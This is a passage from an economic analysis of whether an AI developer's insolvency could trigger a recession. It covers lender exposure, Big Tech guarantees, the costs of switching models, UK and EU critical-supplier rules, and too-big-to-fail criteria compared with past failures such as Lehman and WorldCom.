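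Banks in the euro area have far less at stake. By June 2026 they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, and €11 billion of that was undrawn, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), writes in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that banks remain "strongly positioned to absorb shocks". He adds that their links with funds and other non-banks could still hurt them, even if their own exposure to AI is not material.

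### Promises that don't count as debt

Large technology companies may bear many of the losses before any lender does. For example, a small cloud company that wants to borrow against its chips may ask the chip maker to guarantee their resale value. If the chip maker guarantees $4 billion and the chips sell for only $1 billion, the chip maker owes the other $3 billion, and the lender is protected.

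The Fed counted such promises at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. By mid-2026 they had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments, plus about $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. (EconoTimes puts the leases above $1 trillion, and Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) puts them slightly below.) Their ordinary debt was about $800 billion. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, Reuters, 2026) includes this debt in the Fed's total of more than $3 trillion, but Barr gives that total for the guarantees, commitments and leases alone, which fits the separate figures.

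A box on AI debt financing in the ECB's review estimates that the technology giants had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations at the end of June, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Different definitions or a different set of companies could explain the gap between this figure and the Fed's.

Neither total is a forecast of losses. Barr called the Fed's figure a "potential maximum nominal value", and Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* explains that companies usually report these obligations without discounting them. At 5% interest, a payment of $100 billion due in ten years is worth about $61 billion today. Much of the total also covers rent and electricity that the companies will use, and a guarantee costs nothing if the borrower pays.

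Schroeder reports that the Fed thinks these arrangements could protect the rest of the financial system by letting strong companies absorb the losses of weak ones, but that the strong companies may then have much more at risk than their debts imply. Guarantees on chips are most dangerous when many borrowers default at once, because all their used chips go on sale together and the price collapses. The chips might sell easily after a single bankruptcy in a growing industry.

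Companies may also still be repaying loans for advanced chips after the chips stop being useful. Realtid reports that the ECB is worried about this. A company that borrows for ten years to buy chips that last five must find other income to repay the loan over the last five years, when it also needs new chips.

### Forced sales

Barr worries more about investors who have bought shares with borrowed money than about direct losses on AI debt, because there is still not that much AI debt. Suppose a hedge fund buys $100 of shares with $20 of its own money and $80 of borrowed money, so its holdings are five times its own money. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund has $90 of shares, still owes $80, and has only $10 of its own left. To bring its holdings back to five times its own money, it must sell $40 of shares and repay half its debt.

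Those sales push prices down further, and other borrowers may then have to sell. The selling can spread to shares with no connection to AI, since a fund that needs cash will sell whatever it can. Trading programs could make this worse. Barr warned that if traders rely on a few similar AI models, the models may all react to news in the same way at once.

Leverage among American hedge funds is at its highest since the Fed began collecting the data in 2013. In Europe, American technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of the shares held by non-banks, according to Realtid. *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the ECB considers the safeguards in parts of the non-bank sector "less developed" than those for banks.

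Forced selling ends when investors with cash decide prices are low enough to buy. Funds with modest debts may never have to sell, and a central bank can lend to dealers who would otherwise stop lending to these funds. Barr also regards the large banks' capital as a protection, though he wants supervisors to watch how much the banks have lent to investors with big bets on AI.

### Dearer credit for firms outside AI

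A furniture maker that does no business with the AI industry still has to refinance its loans. If lenders have lost money or become frightened, they may charge it 8% instead of 6%. On a $100 million loan, that costs an extra $2 million a year, which could be enough to make the firm cancel a new production line. When thousands of firms cut back in this way, a slump in one industry becomes a recession.

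Lenders have already become choosier about AI. Some planned bond sales have been shelved, and the rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. Realtid adds that the big cloud companies now pay more to borrow relative to other companies with the same credit rating. This is bad for Oracle, but it also means that lenders are distinguishing AI borrowers from other companies. A company outside AI, such as a furniture maker, would be in trouble only if lenders stopped making that distinction.

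An AI slump might eventually help other borrowers. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year for advanced computing, about 31% of all investment-grade borrowing by American non-financial companies. If AI companies stopped borrowing, lenders would have to put that money somewhere else. In a panic they would probably buy government bonds first, so the relief could arrive too late to save a firm whose loan was due that month.

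Central banks normally respond to a slump by cutting interest rates, but they may have less freedom to do so this time. The ECB notes that energy prices have raised inflation, that the major central banks have been tightening policy, and that investors expect further rate rises. A severe slump would reduce inflation and make cuts easier, but policymakers might wait for inflation to fall before cutting.

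### How worried are the official bodies?

The New York Fed asked 23 market contacts in September and October 2026 what might shock the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty of them (87%) included AI in their answers, compared with 10 of 20 in the spring. According to Báo Mới's *Rủi ro AI đứng đầu khảo sát ổn định tài chính* (2026), the contacts came from banks, securities firms, investment funds and advisory organisations, and their answers are not a Fed forecast.

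The sample is small, and "AI" covered several fears, including cyberattacks. The survey shows that worry has spread, but not how likely participants thought a crash was or whether a developer's insolvency would cause one. A year earlier, participants told the Fed that a turn in sentiment about AI could cause large losses, weaken the job market and make credit harder to get (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

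The Fed calls the banking system sound and resilient, but it describes how disappointing company profits could lead to a downturn through falling share prices, tighter credit and less investment. The ECB warns that cheaper AI models or trouble financing data centres could undermine the high profits investors expect. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, judges the risks to the economy and to financial stability to be moderate, although the boom depends on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. The International Monetary Fund has also warned about an AI boom built on debt, according to a headline in Realtid.

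In all of these accounts, the trouble starts with disappointing returns, higher financing costs or a change in sentiment across the industry, not with the insolvency of a single developer.

### Would the insolvency be the cause?

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June, helps explain how investors generally could lose faith in AI even if the technology works. Studies of individual tasks often find that AI saves 20% to 50% of the time. Estimates for the whole economy tend to put the gain in productivity growth below 1% over a long horizon, because businesses find it hard to adopt AI widely and fit it into their work. A useful product could therefore still disappoint investors who expected faster returns. If they withdrew their money, OpenAI would be among the first to run out, because it depends heavily on outside funding. A recession might then begin a few weeks after OpenAI's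 bankruptcy without the bankruptcy having caused it.

Alternatively, OpenAI's failure could itself change what other people do. It could force leveraged investors to sell, as described above. It could also lead investors to conclude that if the company with the best-known AI product can't make money, no one can. This effect would be strongest if the failure came as a surprise, but OpenAI's losses and stalled sales are already well known. Investors can also now judge Anthropic's health from its published accounts instead of guessing at it from OpenAI's.

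The way to tell a trigger from a symptom is to look at the rivals, both before and after the bankruptcy.

If OpenAI's insolvency were only a symptom, Anthropic and the others would already be struggling to raise money or find customers. Their share prices would have been falling for months, and the bankruptcy would change little. If it were the trigger, investors who had been funding them readily would suddenly refuse, even though their customers kept paying. Their sales might even rise as ChatGPT's users looked for a replacement. It would be less harmful if OpenAI simply lost to its competitors. They would gain its customers, take over some of its data centres and suffer, at worst, a brief fall in their share prices.

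By early December 2026 the evidence pointed towards this last case. Anthropic's shares had risen well above their offer price while OpenAI was struggling to raise money, so investors were not treating the two companies as one bet. Bond investors were more pessimistic, and Barr noted that borrowing costs had risen significantly for financially weaker companies. This doesn't necessarily mean that lenders and shareholders disagreed. A shareholder can make many times their money if AI succeeds, while a lender receives only interest and so cares more about failure.

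A developer's insolvency and a recession could share a cause, which would make it hard to tell whether one led to the other. Higher interest rates, for example, would hurt OpenAI, its rivals and homebuyers at once. Cheaper AI models could ruin several developers, but their former customers would benefit, and the cheaper models would still need data centres to run on.

### Eisman's claim

Eisman said that an OpenAI bankruptcy would put the United States into recession immediately. The table compares two cases, using the assumptions from the calculations above. In the first, only OpenAI's suppliers cut back. They cancel roughly $180 billion of building a year, equal to the annual value of OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments through 2030, and find no other tenants. OpenAI also becomes worthless, and its suppliers' shares lose $2 trillion, all of it owned by American households. In the second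 case, the whole industry halves its spending and the stock market falls by 20%.

| | OpenAI fails and other companies carry on | Investors lose faith in AI as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly building cancelled | $180 billion | $425 billion |
| Lost output, if half of that is imports | 0.3% of GDP | 0.7% of GDP |
| Lost share wealth | $3.25 trillion | $12 trillion |
| Lost household spending | 0.2% to 0.3% of GDP | 0.8% to 1.1% of GDP |
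| Growth before these losses | 2% | 1%, because AI investment stops rising |
| Growth after them | About 1.4% | Between −0.4% and −0.8% |

These rough estimates leave out forced sales, more expensive credit and any help from the government or the central bank. They suggest that OpenAI's bankruptcy alone would slow the economy without causing a recession, even on assumptions that exaggerate the damage. A general retreat from AI could well cause a recession, but a much milder one than that of 2007 to 2009, when American output fell by about 4%. This is consistent with Eisman's own view that an AI downturn would not be comparable to 2008.

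His October claim therefore holds only if OpenAI's failure quickly causes the general retreat. Singh argues that Microsoft and Meta invest for fear of being left behind, which would explain such a retreat. But a company afraid of falling behind OpenAI might be just as afraid of falling behind Anthropic or Google. The large companies also couldn't stop spending at once, because Anthropic owes large payments under its existing contracts and the big technology companies have signed leases that haven't begun. In the short run, these commitments, which worry the Fed, would keep money flowing to builders and chip makers.

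OpenAI has enough cash to last more than a year, so it would go bankrupt overnight only if something extraordinary happened, such as the discovery of a huge fraud or an accident serious enough for governments to shut down its models. Investors might then pull out of the rest of the industry because of that event, whether or not OpenAI went bankrupt.

Eisman's claim would be easier to defend if the rest of the economy were already barely growing. With underlying growth of 0.5% instead of 2%, the losses in the table's first case would be enough to stop growth, and a little forced selling or slightly higher borrowing costs could then push the economy into recession.

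## What would stop working if a developer's models became unavailable?

The recession estimates include cancelled construction and lost share wealth, but not the work that would be disrupted if people lost access to the failed developer's models. An insolvent OpenAI would probably keep ChatGPT running for a while, so a sudden and complete loss is worse than the expected case.

### Who depends on the models

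Most people who use AI models use them directly, through a chatbot. If ChatGPT disappeared, its users would lose their saved conversations, but they could switch to a rival within minutes.

Businesses often reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and use the replies. A business may also depend on a model without knowing it. Suppose an insurer buys claims software from a vendor, and the software sends every claim to Claude for a summary. If Claude goes offline, the insurer's claims pile up, even though the insurer has no contract with Anthropic.

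Programmers depend on the models more heavily, because they now hand whole tasks to coding agents. Anthropic, for example, states in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A long failure of Claude could therefore slow the engineers trying to repair it.

The most detailed figures on business use come from a survey of 196 British financial firms, published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and a regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems, up from 17% in 2022, and 53% of the systems that the firms considered most important (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Three companies accounted for 54% of the firms' relationships with model suppliers (Lewis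 Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026), up from 44% in 2024 (CMS, *BoE/FCA*).

These trends are less certain than they look. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms changed between surveys and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. Counting relationships also gives a small trial the same weight as a bank's main model, so a developer could do much more or much less of the work than its share implies.

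The firms would also lose less than the 53% figure suggests, since they rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important. Although 80% had deployed agents, only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action that a person then approves, so without the model, staff could still approve loans, but more slowly.

### What happened when models went offline

Most interruptions so far have been short. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API returned errors for more than ten hours after a routine update cut many servers off from the network. At the worst point about a third of ChatGPT requests failed, so most people could get through by retrying. Claude and Anthropic's API went down briefly on 10 September that year. On 18 November, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable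 for many users for about three hours.

None of these outages visibly affected any country's output, but losing a few hours of work would have too small an effect to show up in the statistics. People can also postpone work during a short outage and catch up the next day.

Economists have studied one longer interruption. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for most of April 2023 because of action by the country's data-protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while more people began using tools to bypass internet blocks. In a later version of the study, with over 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code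 without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is weak evidence about what would happen now. ChatGPT was four months old, and programmers mostly copied text into and out of it. Today's agents do much more of the programming, so the first few days without them could be worse. Programmers also couldn't get round a shutdown of the developer's servers the way they could get round a national block. But they now have many more alternatives than they had in 2023.

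A more recent case shows how suddenly a model can become unavailable. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the American government ordered the company to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using that model and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026). Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back early under a separate approval. Other customers waited just under three weeks for Fable 5, which returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

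The suspension was a mild test of losing a developer. Few companies could have come to depend on a model in three days, and *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026) notes that all the other Claude models stayed available. A customer could go back to the Claude model it had used the week before, under the same contract and through the same API. If Anthropic had shut down completely, that older model would have become unavailable too.

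Customers can also lose access to a developer's models while the models still work. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, Nolan reports. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

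Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or go elsewhere. Its accounts show no sign that many did, since it took in more money in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year. The effect on the military is harder to see from outside. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the department up to six months to stop using Claude, which gives a rough idea of how long a very large organisation expects a changeover to take. A bankrupt developer's customers might get much less notice.

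### What switching takes

A company first has to find out where it uses the lost model. When Fable 5 went offline, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to also look for indirect connections, such as a sales platform that calls Claude in the background. Clients then had to disable or reroute those connections and record the substitute they used. This could take a while at a British bank, because only 24% of the firms in the survey claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought from others, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves.

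Sending requests to a different model can be quick, but getting equally good answers from it is harder. Suppose a company uses a model to sort 10,000 customer complaints a day, and has adjusted its instructions until the model gets 97% right. With the same instructions, a rival's model might get 90% right, which means 700 more mistakes a day. The company would then have to rewrite the instructions and test them on complaints whose correct category it already knows.

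A business that switches models without testing may not notice the new model's mistakes, because the model still answers every request on time. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation and points out that software built to detect outages would report the service as healthy. This can also happen without a switch. In August and early September 2025, technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks while the service stayed up.

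Agents are harder to move because they act on a company's systems. Before a new coding agent can read the company's code and run programs, somebody has to decide what it may access and check that it stays within those limits. The company may also have paid for extra training that exists only in the lost model's weights. Files stored with the developer could be unavailable until someone restarts its servers.

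Even a company that has prepared for all of this needs a rival with spare computing capacity. Suppose one developer handles 40% of all requests, and its rivals handle the other 60% and could handle a tenth more than they do now. If that developer failed, they could take on six of the missing 40 percentage points, or 15% of the displaced work. They would probably favour customers who pay well and ration free users. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), through which the Bank of England and the FCA consult industry, noted that concentrated supplies of computing power and expertise could limit how firms respond when a widely used AI service fails. The shortage would ease if rivals could rent the failed developer's data centres, but they would need time to set up their own models there.

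Whether switching to another model is worthwhile depends on how long the current one will be unavailable. If switching costs a company $200,000 and each day without the model costs it $10,000, waiting is cheaper for any interruption shorter than 20 days. Fable 5 came back slightly sooner than that, so this company would have saved money by waiting, but nobody could have known that in June. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, written for lawyers, concludes that nothing critical should depend on a single model.

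After a permanent loss, customers gain nothing by waiting, so they all have to switch at the same time and compete for the same spare capacity.

### What a lost supplier costs the economy

A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 gives a first estimate of the lost output. If a supplier becomes slightly less productive, the percentage fall in national output equals the percentage fall in the supplier's productivity times its sales divided by GDP. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 amounts to almost $70 billion a year, or about 0.22% of America's $32 trillion GDP. If Anthropic delivered 10% less with the same staff and machines, American output would fall by 0.022%, or $7 billion a year. The true figure would be lower, because some of its customers are abroad.

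Hulten's theorem works for small shocks because customers tend to buy a service until the last dollar they spend on it brings them only about a dollar of benefit. Losing a little of the service therefore deprives them of roughly what they were paying for that amount, but losing all of it also takes away the uses that were worth far more than the price. A household that loses 1% of its water can use less on the lawn, but losing all of it would do much more harm than the amount on the water bill.

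*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, extends Hulten's theorem to large shocks. In their account, the damage from such a shock depends heavily on how easily buyers can switch to something else. Allowing for this almost tripled their estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output.

Economists measure ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2 and a service becomes 1% more expensive relative to everything else, buyers reduce their relative use of it by about 2%. A higher elasticity means the service is easier to replace.

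In a simple version of the calculation, the economy combines two inputs: the developer's service, x, and everything else, z. Both equal 1 today. If s is the developer's share and σ is the elasticity, then

output = [s·x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)·z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

When the service disappears, x becomes 0 and output falls from 1 to (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)). With a share of 0.22% and an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 2 and output falls by about 0.4%. With an elasticity of 1.1, the exponent is 11 and the loss is about 2.4%.

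| Elasticity of substitution | Exponent | Lost output | Lost output per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.27% | $87 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 0.44% | $140 billion |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.65% | $210 billion |
| 1.1 | 11 | 2.4% | $760 billion |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. No one has reliably measured the relevant elasticity, which is between a single developer's models and everything else a customer could use, including rival models and human workers. At an elasticity of 1 or less, the formula implies that losing one AI company would reduce American output to zero, which is absurd because the economy worked without any of these models in 2022.

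That comparison with 2022 also suggests that 2.4% is too high for a lasting loss. Once people had readjusted, they could hardly be worse off than if the developer had never existed, and economists mostly estimate that AI as a whole adds less than 1% to productivity growth. A low elasticity is more realistic for the first weeks, when customers haven't yet switched. With an elasticity of 1.1 for one month and 2 for the next eleven, the loss over the year would be about 0.6% of output.

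The same calculation for OpenAI, whose sales run at about $50 billion a year, gives roughly 0.4%. If OpenAI's bankruptcy alone reduced American growth from 2% to about 1.4%, losing its models as well would reduce it to about 1%, which would still not be a recession. However, sales are a poor measure of how much people value a service that most users get for free, and GDP also leaves out most of that value, so the loss to ChatGPT's users could be considerably larger than the loss of output.

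### How good are the substitutes?

Several companies still compete at the frontier in 2026, so customers of any one of them have alternatives if its models become unavailable. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly, though they expected fierce competition among models slightly behind the frontier. They reasoned that training a leading model is expensive, as it still is, while running it for one more customer is cheap, so the biggest developer can spread its costs over the most users.

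The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind by only three or four months on average. A company whose software worked well four months ago could probably manage with a model of that quality. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can also keep using it even if the model's developer goes bankrupt.

But an average score on capability tests may not show larger gaps on particular kinds of work, such as long programming tasks. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some banks and governments will not use them. A company that wants to run an open-weight model itself needs suitable chips and staff who can operate them.

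Many large companies already use several models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% were using five or more. That figure overstates how many could quickly replace a lost model, because a company may use one model for programming and another for customer service without having tested either on the other task. Some of the officers also said AI agents were making it harder to switch models.

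A second supplier helps less if both suppliers rely on the same cloud company or the same chips. If two models are each offline 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they will be offline together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each model's downtime comes from a shared cloud service, they will be offline together for about 44 hours a year. The Cloudflare fault was a shared failure of this kind and disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at once. A cloud outage in October 2025 affected many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system.

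Shared infrastructure matters much less if a single developer goes bankrupt. OpenAI's insolvency, for example, would not shut down Amazon's data centres. The risk from shared clouds comes mainly from problems at the cloud companies.

### What the British and European rules cover

British regulators already require banks and insurers to plan for losing a supplier. A firm must identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each it could tolerate, and show that it can stay within that limit under severe but plausible conditions. Suppose a bank decides its customers can go without payments for at most a day, and its fraud checks run on Claude. The bank must be able to resume payments within a day without Claude, perhaps with an older fraud program and staff who check the doubtful cases.

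Shelby argues that many firms check whether their AI is accurate and fair without asking how they would keep operating if it became unavailable, because different departments handle the two questions. He gives little direct evidence of how common this is, but the British survey offers some support. Many firms described their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

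No bank can see how many others depend on the same supplier, so Britain also has a regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. These regulators can gather information, assess how well a supplier would cope with disruption and make rules for it, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. One rule requires suppliers to prepare for the end of a service, including its orderly transfer to someone else where possible.

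In July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four critical third parties, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Google Cloud and Google DeepMind share a parent company, but the oversight applies only to particular services that the financial sector relies on, so it doesn't make Google DeepMind a regulated AI developer.

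In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. After the July round, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

The European Union's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other information technology, so a bank must test it and manage its supplier. European authorities had designated 19 critical providers by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Their November 2025 list includes the big cloud companies, IBM and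 Bloomberg, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Mondaq reports that the authorities considered how easily customers could replace each provider.

Starting with the cloud companies was reasonable because a cloud failure can take several developers' models offline together. The three largest cloud companies also accounted for 79% of British financial firms' relationships with cloud providers, a higher concentration than among model suppliers. The case for adding AI developers may soon be stronger. In the British survey, 40% of firms rated dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

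Designation would help most with technical outages, because regulators could make a developer test its backups and explain how it would restore service. It would not have stopped the American government from ordering Fable 5 offline. Neither regime gives regulators money to keep an insolvent developer's servers running.

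## Does any AI developer meet the tests for a firm too big to fail?

British and European regulators rely heavily on judgement to decide which technology suppliers are critical, whereas bank supervisors have a formula for deciding which banks are. Applied literally, the formula would not include OpenAI or Anthropic, because it measures a firm's share of world banking. Its five categories are still useful questions to ask about an AI developer, and past failures show why each matters.

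### How supervisors score a bank

The Basel Committee, through which central banks and bank supervisors from around the world agree common standards, drew up the formula after the 2008 crisis. The rules are in the Basel Committee's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks*. They measure how much damage a bank's failure would do and deliberately ignore how likely the failure is, so a very safe bank can score higher than a reckless one. Each category counts for 20% of the score:

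- Size: the bank's total exposures, which are mostly its loans and investments. Rivals can't quickly take over the work of a very large bank.
- Interconnectedness: what the bank has lent to other financial firms, what it owes them, and the securities it has issued.
- Substitutability: how much it does of jobs that other firms rely on, such as processing payments and looking after investments.
- Complexity: its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), its trading securities and its hard-to-value assets. These make a failed bank slower and more expensive to sort out.
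- Cross-border activity: what it owns and owes outside its home country, which makes it harder for governments to coordinate.

If a bank accounts for 3% of an indicator's total across a sample of large banks, it scores 300 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on that indicator. The committee averages the indicators in each category, then averages the five categories. It caps the substitutability score at 500 points because that category was raising scores more than the committee intended for banks that dominate payments and custody.

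Banks that score 130 or more are listed as global systemically important banks and must hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The November 2025 list had 29 banks, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* (2025).

The sample's total exposures at the end of 2024 were about €112 trillion. OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Even if a dollar counted as a full euro, OpenAI would score about 12 points for size, which would add two or three points to its overall score. Anthropic, with about $237 billion of cash and investments after its share sale, would score about 21 for size. A company would need exposures of more than €7 trillion to reach an overall score of 130 on size alone.

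### A bank run and a funding stop

Banks have a test of their own because they owe money that people can withdraw on demand. Suppose a bank has $10 in cash and $95 in loans, and owes its depositors $100. If it has to sell all its loans in a hurry at 80 cents on the dollar, it raises $76, which brings its cash to $86, and the last depositors in the queue lose $14 in total. Every depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw first, even one who thinks the loans are good, so a rumour can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived.

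OpenAI's shareholders can't withdraw their money in this way. They can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, but the company doesn't have to pay them back. If no one bought new shares from tomorrow, OpenAI's cash would last roughly two years at its present rate of spending. It could use that time to cut back on training, raise prices or look for a buyer. It would probably file for bankruptcy before its cash ran out, since a reorganisation also costs money.

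However, investors in a developer do consider what other investors will do. Suppose a developer needs $40 billion to get through the year, and four investors could each supply $10 billion. If only one does, its money keeps the company going for three months and may then be lost. Each investor therefore has a reason to refuse if it expects the others to, even if the company would do well with full funding.

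This resembles a bank run, except that nobody gains by being the first to refuse. Existing shareholders may even want to invest more to protect their stakes. OpenAI has put considerable pressure on them to do so, according to people close to the matter cited by the Financial Times and relayed by Tom's Hardware.

Some of Anthropic's funding could quickly become more expensive. Under a deal with the chip company Broadcom, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, and the notes may then convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, yearly interest would rise from $3.8 billion to $5.5 billion, and conversion would give Broadcom shares worth about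 $49 billion. This would hurt other shareholders, but Anthropic could pay the extra interest from its revenue of almost $17 billion a quarter.

Customers can leave a developer faster than investors can. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns that slower growth could make it more likely to default under its financing agreements, because many of its computing costs are fixed. But a customer who leaves takes away only future revenue, whereas a depositor withdraws money that the bank has already lent out.

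### Five earlier failures

| Firm | Size | Main creditors | Did the service continue? | What the government did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Cooke & Co., 1873 | A leading American bank, but tiny beside the economy | Depositors and other banks | No | Bought bonds to put cash into the banking system, but did not rescue Cooke | Bank runs, a ten-day closure of the New York Stock Exchange and a long depression |
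| WorldCom, 2002 | $107 billion of assets | Bondholders and banks | Yes | Penalised it for accounting fraud and offered no rescue | It left bankruptcy in 2004, and Verizon bought it in 2006 |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | $639 billion of assets | Short-term lenders, bondholders and trading partners | Partly: Barclays bought the American brokerage within days | Declined to rescue the parent company | Panic in the money markets and a much deeper recession |
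| AIG, 2008 | About $1 trillion of assets | Banks and other trading partners | Yes | Committed about $182 billion | The government got its money back with a profit |
| General Motors, 2008–2009 | $82 billion of assets and $173 billion of debts | Bondholders, a health fund for retired workers, and suppliers | Yes, apart from temporary factory closures | Provided about $50 billion | It left bankruptcy after 40 days, and taxpayers lost about $11 billion |

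The collapse of Jay Cooke's bank shows why size alone doesn't make a firm too big to fail. In the early 1870s the bank agreed to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific, an American railway through thinly populated country. When too few people bought them, the bank lent the railway its depositors' money. Its collapse frightened depositors at other banks, who could not tell which banks had also lent too much to railways.

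But European investors had been pulling back since a stock market crash in Vienna that May, and American companies had already built too many railways, so a slump was probably coming anyway. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875 and finished its line to the Pacific in 1883.

Lehman's failure shows how links between firms can spread a fairly small loss. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that many savers treated like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1% of its assets. When Lehman failed, the fund could no longer promise to repay a full dollar on each dollar invested. Its investors tried to withdraw about $40 billion within two days, and investors in other funds began to leave. The government then had to guarantee money-market funds across the country. Lehman's operations abroad made things worse, because hedge funds that had left assets with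 its London office could not get them back for months or years.

The insurer AIG is the best example of complexity. It had promised to compensate banks if hundreds of billions of dollars of debt went bad. The contracts required it to hand over cash as security if its own credit rating fell. When the rating agencies downgraded AIG on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, AIG suddenly needed billions of dollars, even though most of the debts it had insured had not defaulted. Its ordinary insurance subsidiaries kept paying claims.

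General Motors' customers could easily buy a Ford or a Toyota instead, but its suppliers could not replace the lost income as easily. Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, asked Congress to help his competitors because Ford bought parts from many of the same suppliers and might have had to stop production if they failed. AI developers also share suppliers. CoreWeave rents computing power to OpenAI and has a deal with Anthropic reported at $6.8 billion, so if OpenAI's failure bankrupted CoreWeave, Anthropic could lose some computing capacity.

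WorldCom, a telephone and internet company, failed very differently from Lehman. It owed about $41 billion, and its managers had inflated its profits by billions. In bankruptcy it stopped paying interest on its old debts while customers kept paying their phone bills, and a new loan of up to $2 billion helped keep the network running. Its bondholders had good reason to want this, because a working network was their best chance of getting some money back. Lehman's short-term lenders, by contrast, wanted their money or collateral immediately, and each one that left made the remaining lenders less safe.

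WorldCom's failure still did a lot of harm. Shareholders lost everything, bondholders recovered a little over a third of their money, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. The collapse came near the end of a slump in which telecoms investors lost around $2 trillion. But the American economy, which had been in recession in 2001, kept growing after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic score

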